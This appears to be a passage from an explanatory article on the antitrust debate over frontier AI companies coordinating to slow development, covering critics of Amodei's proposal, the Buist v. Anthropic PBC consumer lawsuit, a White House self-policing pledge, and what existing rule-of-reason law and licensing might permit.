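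Critics outside government also doubted the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that every part of his proposal would help Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. Other companies, for instance, would have to adopt testing that Anthropic already did. Karpf also expected the embedded evaluators to lose their independence. Evaluators paid a fifth as much as the employees they worked beside would eventually apply for jobs there, and the money to match those employees' salaries would probably come from Anthropic investors. Bank supervisors face the same temptation, but the law requires banks to admit them. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they too proposed a way for companies to hold safety talks.

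### The lawsuit

Two days after Amodei published his essay, Altman said that OpenAI was not going to wait until Congress passed a law or the companies got an antitrust waiver. A day later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They want to represent a larger class of customers, and AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible victims as paying subscribers. The suit, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, seeks an injunction and triple damages.

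The plaintiffs allege that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They say that Amodei's essay was the offer and Altman's reply was the acceptance, and they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

Stan notes that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. That makes it easy to check but leaves a gap in the evidence, because executives can say publicly that slowing down is wise without promising each other to do it. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows that the companies were working together, but a court would still need to know what they had agreed. The case looks weak if they only compared safety tests, but much stronger if they agreed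 to delay models.

At the White House on 29 September, AI company leaders signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally" binding. The FTC confirmed the same week that it was investigating several AI companies over possible deception and harm to consumers. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, dismissed both, arguing that self-regulation by technology companies had already failed and that Congress should legislate (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)).

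### What existing law allows

Many antitrust specialists think companies can cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room to do this than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed it, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

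Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies that tell each other about a newly discovered security flaw, or develop a common test for dangerous capabilities, would probably have a good defence. A company can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue.

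A slowdown is harder to defend. In 1978 a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by engineers before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that agreed to delay better models would be making a similar argument. One of the Chamber's experts cited this case as a reason why judges and agencies arguably can't weigh safety against lost competition at all. A business review letter wouldn't solve the problem, because customers could still sue, as the four consumers did.

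So existing law seems to permit much of the narrow cooperation that Amodei said he wanted, but probably not a private agreement on how fast to improve models. A licence could limit the pace without an antitrust exemption, because developers would be obeying a public authority rather than an agreement among themselves. Another of the Chamber's experts preferred this general approach, arguing for regulation in advance rather than any change to antitrust law. Under a licence, officials could apply the same limit to newcomers and incumbents, and critics could challenge it in public. But if the leading companies wrote the limit, they could get much of what a cartel would give them, and the government would enforce the limit for them.
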